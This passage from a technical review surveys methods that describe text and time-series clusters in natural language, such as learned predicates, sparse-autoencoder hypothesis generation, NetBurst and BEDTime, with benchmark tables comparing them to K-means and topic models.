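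The version without the continuous step still refines its predicates, but it tries five random suggestions each time instead of the five that best match a vector. On AG News, which has four broad categories, both versions score 0.86. Random suggestions do worse on the other four collections, by 5 points on Wikipedia and by 9 to 14 on the rest. Across all the test collections, the gains from refinement and from the continuous step were both statistically significant (p < 0.001).

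One-hot vectors place every text equally far from all the others, so they do not show which texts are similar. Using them gives worse results than using random suggestions, which suggests that the continuous step depends on the quality of its embeddings. When Zhong and colleagues used a different neural embedding model, the average F1 score was 0.60 and the surface similarity was 0.59, so the method does not seem to depend on one particular model.

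Flan-T5 tends to miss texts that fit a description, which probably lowered all of these scores. Fitting cannot correct this, because the loss is computed from the assigner's outputs and counts a wrongly rejected text as part of the background.

### Predicting a label instead of forming clusters

The classification version starts with texts that already belong to known classes, and looks for predicates that distinguish them. Each class $c$ has a weight for every predicate, and a text's score for the class is the sum of the weights of the predicates that are true of it:

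$$p(y=c\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,W_c\cdot[\![\vec\phi]\!](x)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\,W_{c'}\cdot[\![\vec\phi]\!](x)}}$$

This is ordinary logistic regression, except that the program also has to find the features. The learning algorithm is the same apart from the weights, which now come from fitting the regression.

The test collection for this version has 5,000 news articles in 20 classes. Each class combines a topic, a place and a language, such as sports articles in English about Japan. The method has to recover the separate predicates from these combinations. Its F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.51 for direct prompting and 0.68 without the continuous step.

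Zhong and colleagues also used the classifier to study what makes a photograph memorable. They gave it image captions, each labeled by whether people remembered the image better than the median. Images that fit the description "portrays a sense of tranquility" were less likely to be memorable, and those that fit "highlights specific emotions or expressions" were more likely to be, which agrees with an earlier manual analysis. With two classes and one predicate, the classifier does the same task as Dunlap and colleagues' program, which describes how two sets of images differ.

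Similar models are studied under the name concept bottleneck models. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) uses the same kind of regression on questions such as "Does the doctor note describe an elderly patient?", but treats the choice of questions as uncertain too. This is sensible because different sets of predicates can often predict a label about equally well.

### Slow checks and overlapping categories

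Fitting takes little computation, but computing denotations takes a lot, because a language model has to check every candidate predicate against every text. When Zhong and colleagues sorted 1,024 chatbot questions into six categories, they tried about 100 predicates, which took about 100,000 calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept the sample small for this reason. The same search on a million texts would take about 100 million calls.

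They also ran the method inside each of the six categories, and the resulting tree has two other faults. Some descriptions overlap a good deal. One top-level category is about screenplays and another is about help with writing or editing text. "Dialogue writing" appears as a subcategory of both, and both times the example is a request for a scene about the same fictional teenager.

The loss may explain part of this. The algorithm would quickly remove an exact duplicate, because a duplicate doesn't reduce the loss. But a predicate that shares half its texts with another still reduces the loss somewhat, so it stays until the algorithm finds a better one. The algorithm had only five rounds of refinement in this analysis.

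The other fault is that some subcategories do not fit inside their parents. For example, requests for "feedback or evaluation" have a subcategory for requests to summarise information, although a summary is neither. When the method divides a category, it describes differences among the texts there, but the new descriptions do not have to be special cases of the parent's description. The assigner may also have wrongly put some requests for summaries in the feedback category, in which case an accurate description of them would not fit the parent.

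Zhong and colleagues suggest penalising overlap more heavily, having a language model check pairs of descriptions for similarity, and training a small model just to compute denotations. Löwe and Silcock's system includes some checks like these. One model, the critic, checks for redundant clusters and pairs that are hard to tell apart, and another can then read the relevant texts and recommend a merger. Their rules also require a description to define a concept rather than summarise the texts behind it. This should prevent descriptions that depend on one striking example, such as the scene about the teenager. But the system produces a single level of clusters, so it does not handle subcategories.

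### Fewer calls for each predicate

Database researchers also study how to find every text that fits a predicate, an operation they call a semantic filter. Several works from 2026 try to reduce the compute this takes by using a cascade, which *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) describes in general terms. A proxy model that needs less compute scores each text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to fit. The program accepts texts that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to the large model. The user sets a target, such as 95% agreement with the large model, and an acceptable risk of missing it.

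If the proxy could decide whether the predicate holds for 80% of the texts, the 100,000 calls in the chatbot analysis would fall to 20,000. The share it can handle depends on the predicate. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) points out that a proxy based on embeddings captures only similarity of topic and misses the evidence in particular words that many predicates depend on. Such a proxy could probably find texts about programming, but it might not separate people asking for help with a bug from people explaining how they fixed one. The paper's method uses the large model's confidence in its answers to train a better proxy.

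Accuracy is a poor target for narrow descriptions. *Falcon* (2026) tests cascades on six collections with 20 queries each, and the share of texts that fit a query ranges from 0.65% to 97.34%. For a predicate true of 0.65% of texts, a program that always answers "no" is 99.35% accurate but has an F1 score of 0. Clusters are often small, so someone fitting predicates would need a target for recall or F1 instead. A cascade also repeats the large model's mistakes, because its target is agreement with that model rather than with the truth.

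In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) use the same definition of a predicate but a different objective. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and suggests five predicates that set it apart. The program clusters the suggestions by their embeddings and keeps one from each cluster, which removes most duplicates before the checks begin. For 500 texts, this reduces 2,500 suggestions to 500. Asking about ten predicates per call then reduces the number of calls needed to check every predicate on every text from 250,000 to 25,000.

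The program then adds predicates one by one. At each step it chooses the one that most helps a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict the words of each text when given a list of the predicates that are true of that text. Any number of predicates can be true of a text, so this method produces features rather than clusters. Two predicates that mean the same thing should rarely both be chosen, since the second adds no information.

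On collections with five known categories of 100 texts each, the selected predicates matched the categories better than 50 predicates that GPT-4o wrote directly from a sample. Bravansky and colleagues did not run Zhong and colleagues' algorithm, so their tests don't show which objective is better. An objective based on predicting words could also favour predicates about style or format, which affect many words but may not interest the user.

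### Choosing features before describing them

A larger saving comes from postponing the language model until the program has chosen its features. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, do this for the classification problem, for example to find what distinguishes Republican from Democratic speeches. Their method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the text embeddings. This is a small neural network that rebuilds each embedding from a few active features out of about a thousand, and the features often correspond to recognisable concepts.
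2. Fit a regression that predicts the label from the features, with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. Adjust the penalty until the desired number of features remains.
3. Show GPT-4o ten texts in which a feature is strongly active and ten in which it is weakly active, and ask for a concept that separates them. Do this three times and keep the description that best predicts the feature on 200 other texts.

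The autoencoder computes all the features of a text at once without a language model, so the number of language model calls depends on how many descriptions the user wants, not on the number of texts.

This only works if a description predicts the label about as well as its feature does. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much it can lose. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in the average label between texts with and without the feature $Z$, and let $S(\hat Z)$ be the same difference for the description $\hat Z$. If the label lies between 0 and 1, then

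$$S(\hat Z)\ \ge\ S(Z)-\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\Pr[Z=0])}$$

where precision and recall measure how well the description matches the feature. Suppose a feature changes the average label by 0.30, its description has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.90, and each is absent from 95% of texts. The description then changes the average label by at least 0.19. The program can therefore look for predictive features first and concentrate on describing those accurately.

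Movva and colleagues also reran Zhong and colleagues' method with newer models, using GPT-4o as the proposer and GPT-4o-mini as the assigner. In three of their tests, the label indicated only whether a text belonged to any of several narrow topics, such as episodes of *The Simpsons*, and each method had to recover the separate topics. The table gives the average F1 scores, along with the time and cost of a run on speeches from the US Congress.

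| Method | Wikipedia, 5 topics | Wikipedia, 15 topics | US bills, 5 topics | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 905 min | $69.92 |
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 18 min | $1.29 |
| BERTopic with written labels | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 3 min | $0.19 |

HypotheSAEs ran about 50 times as fast as the older method and cost about a fiftieth as much, although it used 114,000 speeches and the older method only 20,000. It was also far more accurate, but this is weak evidence about clustering, because a single yes-or-no label gives much less information about the separate topics than the 20 classes in Zhong and colleagues' own test. The scoring was also stricter, because it paired predicates with topics one to one. BERTopic, which forms its clusters without using the label, came close to HypotheSAEs on the bills.

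With real labels, HypotheSAEs did better than both the older method and BERTopic. Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches, 45 of its 60 descriptions still predicted the label in new texts when one regression included all the descriptions from a collection. The older method had 24 such descriptions and BERTopic had 23.

The middle step can be any regression, so a researcher can also add other variables to it. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method this way. For example, a researcher could look for differences between the parties that remain after controlling for the subject of the speech.

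### Better descriptions from sorted texts

With newer models, the assigner is less of an obstacle than it was with Flan-T5. In *ClusterFusion*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested the two roles separately, using GPT-4o for both. In their method, the proposer reads a long list of texts and writes K topics with definitions, and the assigner then places each text in one topic. The table gives the clustering accuracy, in percent, on banking questions, requests to a virtual assistant and Twitter posts.

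| Topics | Bank77 | CLINC | Tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from texts in random order | 62.7 | 77.6 | 71.6 |
| Written from texts sorted by similarity | 68.3 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| Correct topics supplied | 88.8 | 91.0 | 92.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that assignment is already close to its limit and that the remaining difficulty is in finding the topics. This is clearly true of Bank77, where the correct topics would add about 20 points. On the other two collections, the correct topics would add only 4 or 5 points, and the assigner's errors lower the score by more than that.

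Sorting had a striking effect, given that the proposer had exactly the same texts each time. Xu and colleagues think that a language model finds it harder to connect similar texts when they are far apart in a long prompt. If so, the sorted lists in Zhong and colleagues' discretisation step may help for a similar reason, as well as by conveying the information in the scores. The gain on the Twitter posts is uncertain, though, because accuracy with sorted texts had a standard deviation of 8.6 points between runs.

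Like TopicGPT, Xu and colleagues' method assigns topics with only one call per text. Limiting the calls this way is harder while the predicates are still changing, because the fitting algorithm has to check which texts each new candidate is true of before keeping or rejecting it.

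## Describing change over time and clusters of time series

Describing data that change over time involves two tasks. One is to describe how the content of dated texts changes, such as which kinds of question people ask a chatbot more often than they did a year ago. The other is to group sequences of numbers, such as heart rates or network traffic, and describe what the sequences in each group have in common. The tasks need different methods because a language model can check a description of a text by reading the text, which is much harder to do with a long list of numbers.

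### Predicates with changing weights

Zhong and colleagues model texts ordered by date, one per time step, with predicates and weights, as in their clustering model, but let the weights change over time. The probability $p(x\mid\vec\phi,w_t)$ of seeing text $x$ at step $t$ has the same formula as before, with that step's weights $w_t$.

Suppose a predicate is true of 25 texts in a collection of 100, and all other weights are 0. Its weight then determines how likely the next text is to fit it:

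| Weight | Chance that the text fits the predicate |
|---|---|
| −1 | 11% |
| 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 71% |

The weights follow a random walk: each one equals its previous value plus a random step from a normal distribution with variance $1/\lambda$. This assumption adds a penalty to the loss, the first term below:

$$\mathcal L=\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\lVert w_t-w_{t-1}\rVert^2-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid\vec\phi,w_t)$$

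The penalty is necessary because there is only one text at each step. Without it, the loss would be lowest if a weight rose whenever the text fit the predicate and fell whenever it didn't, and the resulting curve would show no trend. With the penalty, a rise from 0 to 2 adds 2λ to the loss if it happens in a single step, but only 0.02λ if it is spread over a hundred equal steps. The user chooses λ. A small value lets the curve follow noise, and a very large one makes it almost flat.

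The program finds the predicates with the same algorithm it uses for clustering, but also keeps candidates with a strong negative correlation. A predicate that becomes rarer is as informative as one that becomes more common, since its weight can go down.

Dynamic topic models, which Blei and Lafferty introduced in 2006, also assume gradual random change, but they apply it to the words within a topic. Each period has its own version of each topic, similar to the previous one, so the model can show how a subject's vocabulary changes. For example, a topic about communications might give "telegraph" a high probability in the early periods and "wireless" in later ones. In the predicate model, only the weights of the descriptions change, so the same shift would have to appear as one predicate's weight falling and another's rising. The predicate model is easier to read, though, because ten predicates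 produce ten phrases and ten curves, while ten topics over twenty periods produce 200 word lists.

### Testing the model on known trends

To test whether the method finds the right predicates, Zhong and colleagues made collections in which they controlled the trends. They used *New York Times* articles, some in translation, with four topics, four locations and four languages. In the main collection, all 12 predicates vary. Each one's weight follows a sine curve between −1 and 1 that completes one cycle over 2,048 steps, and each predicate peaks at a different time. They drew one article per step according to these weights. In each of three simpler collections, only the topic, the language or the location varies.

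The table gives the F1 score for each collection, with averages for F1 and surface similarity.

| Version | Topic | Language | Location | All three | Average F1 | Average surface similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| No continuous step | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| No refinement | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
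| Articles in random order | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Direct prompting | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The most important comparison is with the fourth row, where the articles are shuffled. A language model given news articles will generate predicates about topics, places and languages whether or not these change over time, so some will match the references anyway. Shuffling removes the order of the articles but keeps the articles themselves, the references, both language models and the number of predicates the same. Without the order, the method still scores 0.47 from the articles' content alone. The remaining 0.17 comes from the order of the articles, and the difference in surface similarity is larger, at 0.30.

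The order adds the least for language (0.10) and the most for location (0.22), possibly because four languages are obvious in any sample of the articles, while a place may be only one of many details in a story. The difference between the full and shuffled versions was statistically significant (p = 0.006), although the test compares only four collections.

The full method's scores are better than they look, because on the three simpler collections even exactly correct predicates would average only 0.75.

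But the benchmark probably suits the method, because Zhong and colleagues generated the data from their own model, with weights that change smoothly. Real change can be sudden, for example when a war starts, and the squared penalty would make the model spread such a jump over many steps. They also didn't run a dynamic topic model on these collections, so the results don't show which approach is better at finding change.

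### Chatbot questions and a simulated recommender

Zhong and colleagues then looked for trends in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. They took the opening message from 1,000 conversations and asked for four predicates. The predicate "requests writing or content creation", which includes stories based on a given prompt, became more common over time.

To draw the curve for a predicate, they updated its frequency $f_t$ with each new message:

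$$f_t=0.99\,f_{t-1}+0.01\,[\![\phi]\!](x_t)$$

A message's influence on the curve therefore halves after about 69 more messages. They also shuffled the messages 100 times and shaded the range the curve covered across these random orders. If the user picked the predicate in advance and the real curve leaves the shaded range, the departure is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the program picked these predicates because they changed in these same messages. A search through many predicates will find some that seem to change even in random data, so the shaded range is too narrow for predicates chosen this way. Repeating the whole search on shuffled messages would be a fairer check. Even if a trend is real, it may come from a few heavy users who discovered the service halfway through, rather than from a general rise in interest in fiction.

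The second application is a simulation of a social network whose recommender system drifts politically. It starts with equal numbers of liberal and conservative users and runs for ten rounds:

1. Generate 2,000 posts, each with a political score (−1 for liberal, 0 for non-political, 1 for conservative) and a score from −2 to 2 for how engaging it is.
2. Record whether users like each post, and train a classifier to predict this for a random user.
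3. Promote the 20% of posts with the highest predictions.
4. Adjust the share of liberal users according to how many promoted posts suit each group.

For example, suppose 20% of the promoted posts are liberal, 40% are non-political and 40% are conservative. Then 60% suit liberals and 80% suit conservatives, so the share of liberals falls from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43%. In the next round, the classifier learns from a more conservative audience and promotes more conservative posts.

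The process shifts in this direction because, in Zhong and colleagues' formula, simulated conservative users prefer conservative posts, but liberal users respond only to how engaging a post is.

GPT-4o turned the promoted posts into text, and the time-series model searched the text for three predicates. Posts that fit "expresses patriotic sentiments" and "champions specific policies" became more common, and those that fit "poses a question to engage the audience" became rarer. Zhong and colleagues say these predicates exactly recover the three underlying trends: more conservative, less non-political and less engaging.

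This seems generous. The predicates point in the right directions, but liberals champion policies too, and asking a question is only one way to make a post engaging. Someone who didn't know how the simulation worked might conclude that users had become more patriotic, without suspecting the recommender. The predicates describe what changed in the posts, and finding the cause would take a separate investigation.

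### Giving a language model statistics instead of numbers

Language models have difficulty describing numerical series partly because of how they process numbers. A model divides its input into tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) points out that the usual method can split or join digits unpredictably, so two similar numbers may be represented by quite different tokens. One remedy is to put spaces between the digits, so that 20.00 becomes "2 0 0 0". This makes the input more consistent but also longer.

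Numbers also mean little on their own. A value of 900 might be ordinary for one computer and alarming for another. Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026), in *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, warn that a model without suitable constraints may give explanations that the data don't support, but they don't measure how often this happens.

Averaging the time series in a cluster can destroy the pattern they share. Two smooth daily cycles of the same size that peak twelve hours apart average to a flat line. Statistics such as "has one peak a day" or "varies by 40% around its mean" are the same for both series, so the average of these statistics still describes the cluster. Most systems therefore compute statistics first and then have a language model put them into words. Some methods don't use a language model. In *Explaining Clustering of Ecological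 Momentary Assessment Data Through Temporal and Feature Attention*, Ntekouli, Spanakis and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to show which questions and moments distinguish three clusters of people who had answered questions about their mood and behaviour for 28 days.

### NetBurst's descriptions of network traffic

*NETBURST* (Guthula, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes clusters of network traffic. Its main test uses one series of second-by-second traffic for each of about 54,000 internet addresses on a campus network. Network traffic is mostly quiet with occasional bursts, so the system reduces each series to the sizes of its bursts and the gaps between them. A neural network turns these into an embedding of 512 numbers for each series, and K-means divides the embeddings into 500 clusters.

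To describe the clusters, NetBurst uses TSFresh, a program that computes about 770 statistics for each series, such as its median or how much it changes from one second to the next. It needs to choose a few of these for each cluster, and a good choice has to meet two conditions:

- Alignment: within the cluster, series with similar embeddings also have similar values of the statistic. The measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1.
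- Discrimination: the cluster's average differs from the average for all series. The measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. NetBurst divides its absolute value by the largest one for any cluster and statistic, which gives a number $\tilde d$ between 0 and 1.

NetBurst multiplies the two numbers, so a statistic that fails either condition scores close to 0. The interpretability score of cluster $c$ is the sum of its $j$ highest products:

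$$I_c=\sum_{i=1}^{j}a_i\,\tilde d_i$$

Here $a_i$ and $\tilde d_i$ are the alignment and discrimination of the statistic with the $i$-th highest product of the two. For example, a statistic with an alignment of 0.4 and a discrimination of 0.5 adds 0.2 to the score.

Claude Opus 4.6 then receives the names of the cluster's top five statistics and their average values, but none of the series. Guthula and colleagues use a fixed prompt to request exactly two sentences, one about the behaviour of the traffic, in words a network operator would understand, and one about which aspects the statistics measure. They generate each description ten times and keep the version with the most typical wording. The table shows shortened descriptions of five clusters.

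| Rank out of 500 | Score | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.390 | Frequent moderate bursts with rapid transitions |
| 2 | 0.381 | Constantly active, with most volatility at lower intensities |
| 250 | 0.054 | Mostly idle, with occasional bursts far above the usual level |
| 499 | 0.0007 | Highly variable, with sustained bursts that recur regularly |
| 500 | 0.0005 | Rare extreme spikes on a quiet background |

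The descriptions at the bottom sound as confident as those at the top, partly because the prompt tells Claude not to hedge or speculate. The score is useful here because the wording doesn't show that the last two descriptions are less reliable.

Guthula and colleagues checked the five descriptions by drawing ten random series from each cluster and plotting the best and worst matches to the cluster's statistics. In the top two clusters, even the worst match fit the description. In cluster 499, the best and worst matches had the same general pattern but very different intensities.

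They also clustered embeddings from Chronos-2, a forecasting model from Amazon, and scored those clusters the same way. NetBurst's median score was 16 times that of Chronos-2. The best Chronos-2 cluster scored 0.058, about the same as a typical NetBurst cluster. It contained both a series with regular large spikes and one that was nearly flat, so no single description could fit both.

This is good evidence that NetBurst's clusters are easier to describe, but the factor of 16 may be misleading. Dividing by the largest Cohen's d makes every score depend on the most extreme cluster. If the largest value is 10 for one set of clusters and 50 for another, a difference of 5 standard deviations counts as 0.5 in the first set and 0.1 in the second. The comparison is fair only if both sets use the same maximum or have similar ones.

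The score also doesn't measure the quality of the descriptions, because NetBurst computes it without using Claude's sentences, so a high-scoring cluster could still be described badly. Claude receives the cluster's own averages but not those of the other clusters, so it has to guess whether a value is high or low. For example, the first statistic for the top cluster is a variance of 372 in the changes between middling values, which is hard to interpret unless you know what is normal on this network. Buchmüller and colleagues also gave their model statistics for the rest of the data, and NetBurst could easily do the same. Guthula and colleagues have not yet compared the score with the judgement of network operators.

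### How well language models recognise patterns in numbers

Early tests of language models on raw numbers had mixed results. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Time Series Feature Understanding* (Fons, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) tested models on artificial series of 30 to 150 values. The models had to determine whether a feature was present and, if they found it, which kind it was. For seasonality, the kinds were patterns that repeated at a fixed interval, at a shifting interval or at several intervals at once. The table shows GPT-4's F1 scores.

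| Feature | Is it present? | Which kind is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Seasonality | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Volatility | 0.68 | 0.18 |

GPT-4 classified trends almost perfectly but did poorly on seasonality and volatility. Asking it to reason step by step raised its scores on those two only to 0.21 and 0.25. A description such as "shows a seasonal pattern" would have been fairly safe, but a more specific one would often have been wrong.

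In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) turned the same benchmark into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and used them to test gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model answered 55.6% correctly from the raw numbers, 63.0% when it could only analyse them with Python code, and 65.6% with both. Random guessing would get 29.3%.

Code helped most where the answer depends on a calculation. Accuracy rose from 15.0% with raw numbers to 27.5% with code on volatility, and from 28.0% to 46.0% on stationarity (whether a series' statistical properties stay constant). Raw numbers worked better for outliers, which are easy to see in a list, at 74.0% against 64.8% with code. Accuracy on volatility was very low even with code, although current commercial models would probably do better.

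Correct calculations didn't always lead to correct answers. Rechtorík and colleagues used a language model to check the reasoning, and it found misinterpreted results in 33% of the answers from the model with code. In one case, the model with code measured a square wave's period by counting sign changes. The wave stopped crossing zero halfway through, and the model wrongly concluded that the wave had ended. NetBurst's descriptions could have similar errors, because they also depend on a language model interpreting statistics correctly.

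Plots are another way to present a series. *BEDTime* (Sen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) compared plots with raw numbers on five collections of series with known descriptions. In one task, the model decided whether a description was true of a series. In another, it picked the right description out of four. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini.

| Collection | Values per series | True or false: numbers | True or false: plot | One of four: numbers | One of four: plot |
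|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prices | 12 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Short artificial series | 12 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Artificial series from Fons and colleagues | 24–150 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Long artificial signals | 2,048 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Newborns' heart rates | 300 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Plots were better in every case, with the largest gain for the long signals in the second task. But the tests were rather easy, since the wrong descriptions came from series that were as different as possible. On the true-or-false questions, the real data (stock prices and heart rates) were harder to judge than the artificial data. Guessing would score 0.5 on these questions, so 0.69 for heart rates is not very good.

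A plot shows the shape of a series but not its exact values, so *LLaTiSA* (2026) gives the model two images, a plot and a table of the numbers. Other researchers train models specifically for time series, with a separate component that reads the values. In tests by Sen and colleagues, one such model, ChatTS, did worse than GPT-5.4-mini given plots on all five collections. Newer specialised models are improving. *Perceive, Solve, Reason* (2026) reports that its 4-billion-parameter models beat specialised 7-billion-parameter models on seven of eight measures.

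### Scoring descriptions of numerical series

Sen and colleagues also had models write descriptions of the long signals and compared these with the references. They used a language model trained to judge entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "rises steadily with a regular cycle" entails "rises", but not the other way round. When GPT-5.4-mini was given plots, 58% of its descriptions entailed the reference, and in 16% of cases each entailed the other. When it was given raw numbers, the figures were 35% and 5%.

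Three people rated 340 descriptions by older models and found a similar difference. They judged that GPT-4o identified the relevant patterns in 89% of the descriptions it wrote from plots but only 36% of those it wrote from numbers. The descriptions written from numbers were fluent but often got the trend wrong.

These scores are for descriptions of single series. A search for work since 2025 found no study that scores descriptions of numerical clusters against reference descriptions, as Zhong and colleagues do for texts. NetBurst's data have no reference descriptions, so Guthula and colleagues could not have done this.

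Such a test seems feasible. The long signals that Sen and colleagues used already belong to known classes, so a researcher could hide the classes, cluster the signals and compare each cluster's description with that of the matching class. Surface similarity would be measured as it is for texts. F1 would be harder to measure, because an assigner would have to decide which series each description is true of. This is the true-or-false task in the table above, and GPT-5.4-mini would make too many mistakes on it for heart rates.

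Code could replace the assigner for some descriptions. For example, code can check "rises over the period" by testing whether the slope is positive, which gives the same answer every time. But someone would have to check that each test matches the wording of its description. Rechtorík and colleagues examined answers from models working only through code, and in a quarter of them the general approach was right but the specific method or threshold was wrong.

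## How well each method recovers known categories

A direct comparison between descriptions and the older methods exists for texts but not for numerical series. In 2024, Zhong and colleagues tested K-means, a topic model, Propose-Assign-Select and their own learned predicates on the same five collections, and scored the clusters by F1.

### K-means, a topic model and learned predicates

| Collection | Categories | K-means | Learned predicates | Propose-Assign-Select | Topic model |
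|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| *New York Times* | 9 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DBPedia | 14 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Wikipedia | 15 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| US bills | 21 | about 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.33 | about 0.23 |
| Average | | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The two approximate scores for the bills follow from the averages and could be off by up to 0.04.

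On this evidence, grouping texts by natural-language descriptions is almost as accurate as using K-means. K-means is slightly ahead on three collections, and the learned predicates are ahead on AG News and probably on the bills. The largest difference is 0.07, on DBPedia, in favour of K-means. Zhong and colleagues call their method "similar or better" than the classical ones. The averages support "better" for the comparison with the topic model, but only "similar" for the comparison with K-means.

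The topic model scores at least 0.16 lower than the learned predicates on every collection. Its scores on the first three collections in the table are close to those Wang and colleagues got with LDA (0.53, 0.51 and 0.51), so it may be LDA, and the result may not apply to BERTopic, which clusters embeddings. In Diaz-Rodriguez's tests, BERTopic was more accurate than K-means on three of five collections. Pham and colleagues compared TopicGPT with BERTopic, LDA and a version of LDA that users can steer with chosen words, using Wikipedia articles. They measured harmonic mean purity, which, unlike plain purity, also falls when a method splits a category into many clusters. TopicGPT scored 0.74, and the best of the three older methods scored 0.64.

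The learned predicates' small lead over Propose-Assign-Select comes entirely from the bills. On the other four collections together, Propose-Assign-Select is very slightly ahead. It may score low on the bills because it normally chooses from about 30 candidates, and with 21 categories it has to accept most of them, good or bad. However, Zhong and colleagues used the same settings for every collection, whereas Wang and colleagues had adjusted the overlap penalty for collections with many categories.

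K-means also needs far less computation. Zhong and colleagues' benchmark experiments for all their models, including the time series and classification tests, used at most 200 GPU hours and less than $20 of GPT-3.5 calls. Once the texts have been embedded, K-means can cluster 2,048 of them in seconds on a laptop.

The main advantage of descriptions should be that people can read them, but the benchmark doesn't compare them with word lists on this. Learned predicates and Propose-Assign-Select both have an average surface similarity of 0.57, and the classical methods have no such score. The benchmark also doesn't test using a language model to describe the K-means clusters afterwards. This would be useful to test because K-means grouped the texts just as well, and labelling its clusters might produce equally good descriptions with much less computation.

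### Why the bills are harder than the news

Scores tend to fall as the number of categories rises, partly because the score expected by chance also falls. When Wang and colleagues assigned texts to clusters at random, the F1 score was 0.27 on AG News, which has four categories, and 0.11 on DBPedia, which has 14. K-means scored 0.83 on AG News and 0.75 on DBPedia, so it was further above chance on DBPedia.

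The bills are also difficult because some fit more than one category. The categories come from the Congressional Bills Project. *Keyword Assisted Topic Models* (2020) explains that the project's human coders give each bill one primary policy topic from a fixed list. A bill that funds nurse training therefore has to count as either health or education.

Some topics are also tiny. Only 23 of the 32,661 bills in the full collection are about culture, so a random sample of 2,048 would contain one or two. But the average F1 gives every category the same weight, so missing the culture category would lower a method's score by almost 0.05.

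People don't always agree about what belongs in a policy topic. Hoyle and colleagues asked readers to label a BERTopic topic about schools and students. The readers' labels included "High School Student Initiative", "K-12 federal education legislation" and a longer one that also covered education after high school. The readers then rated how well a bill on community colleges fitted the topic, and their ratings varied widely. Agreement on the topic as a whole was below chance, which made it one of the worst cases in the study.

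Pham and colleagues describe three layers of human labels for the Wikipedia articles, with 15, 45 and 279 categories. The benchmark uses only the 15 broadest, so a method that found a sensible category from the middle layer would lose points.

Real collections are often more uneven than benchmarks, so Wang and colleagues also tested both methods with some categories reduced. They removed half the articles from seven of DBPedia's categories, then half of what remained from three of those, and repeated this with three random choices of categories. Propose-Assign-Select lost between 8 and 12 points of F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100), and K-means lost between 10 and 14. In a second test, they left a few articles from four categories in the collection as noise and scored only the other ten categories. Both methods lost 3 points or less. Neither method has a clear advantage on uneven or noisy data,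 at least on this collection.

### Clustering by something other than topic

All five collections in the 2024 comparison are categorized by topic. The results are quite different when the user wants to group texts by another property. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2023 on *New York Times* articles, which have a location as well as a topic, and on their 1,024 machine-written texts, which vary in topic, language and style. They ran K-means on embeddings from two models, E5 and Instructor. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

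| Collection and goal | Random | LDA | K-means (E5) | K-means (Instructor) | Propose-Assign-Select |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topic | 27 | 53 | 86 | 84 | 87 |
| DBPedia, topic | 11 | 51 | 72 | 82 | 71 |
| *New York Times*, topic | 14 | 51 | 67 | 69 | 70 |
| Machine-written, topic | 27 | 28 | 96 | 77 | 98 |
| *New York Times*, location | 13 | 40 | 55 | 54 | 76 |
| Machine-written, language | 27 | 83 | 27 | 25 | 97 |
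| Machine-written, style | 27 | 25 | 27 | 25 | 31 |

When the known categories are topics, the choice of embedding model matters more than whether the method uses descriptions. Changing from E5 to Instructor raises the K-means score by 10 points on DBPedia and lowers it by 19 on the machine-written texts. Propose-Assign-Select is 11 points behind the better K-means version on DBPedia, and within 2 points of it or ahead on every other collection.

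Even that gap may not mean much, because the two methods had the same score when Zhong and colleagues ran both on their own sample of DBPedia. Scores also depend on how the prompts are worded. When Wang and colleagues paraphrased the assigner's prompt without changing its meaning, the score for Propose-Assign-Select fell from 71 to 63 on DBPedia and rose from 76 to 82 on news locations. Differences of a few points in these tables are therefore not a good reason to choose one method over another.

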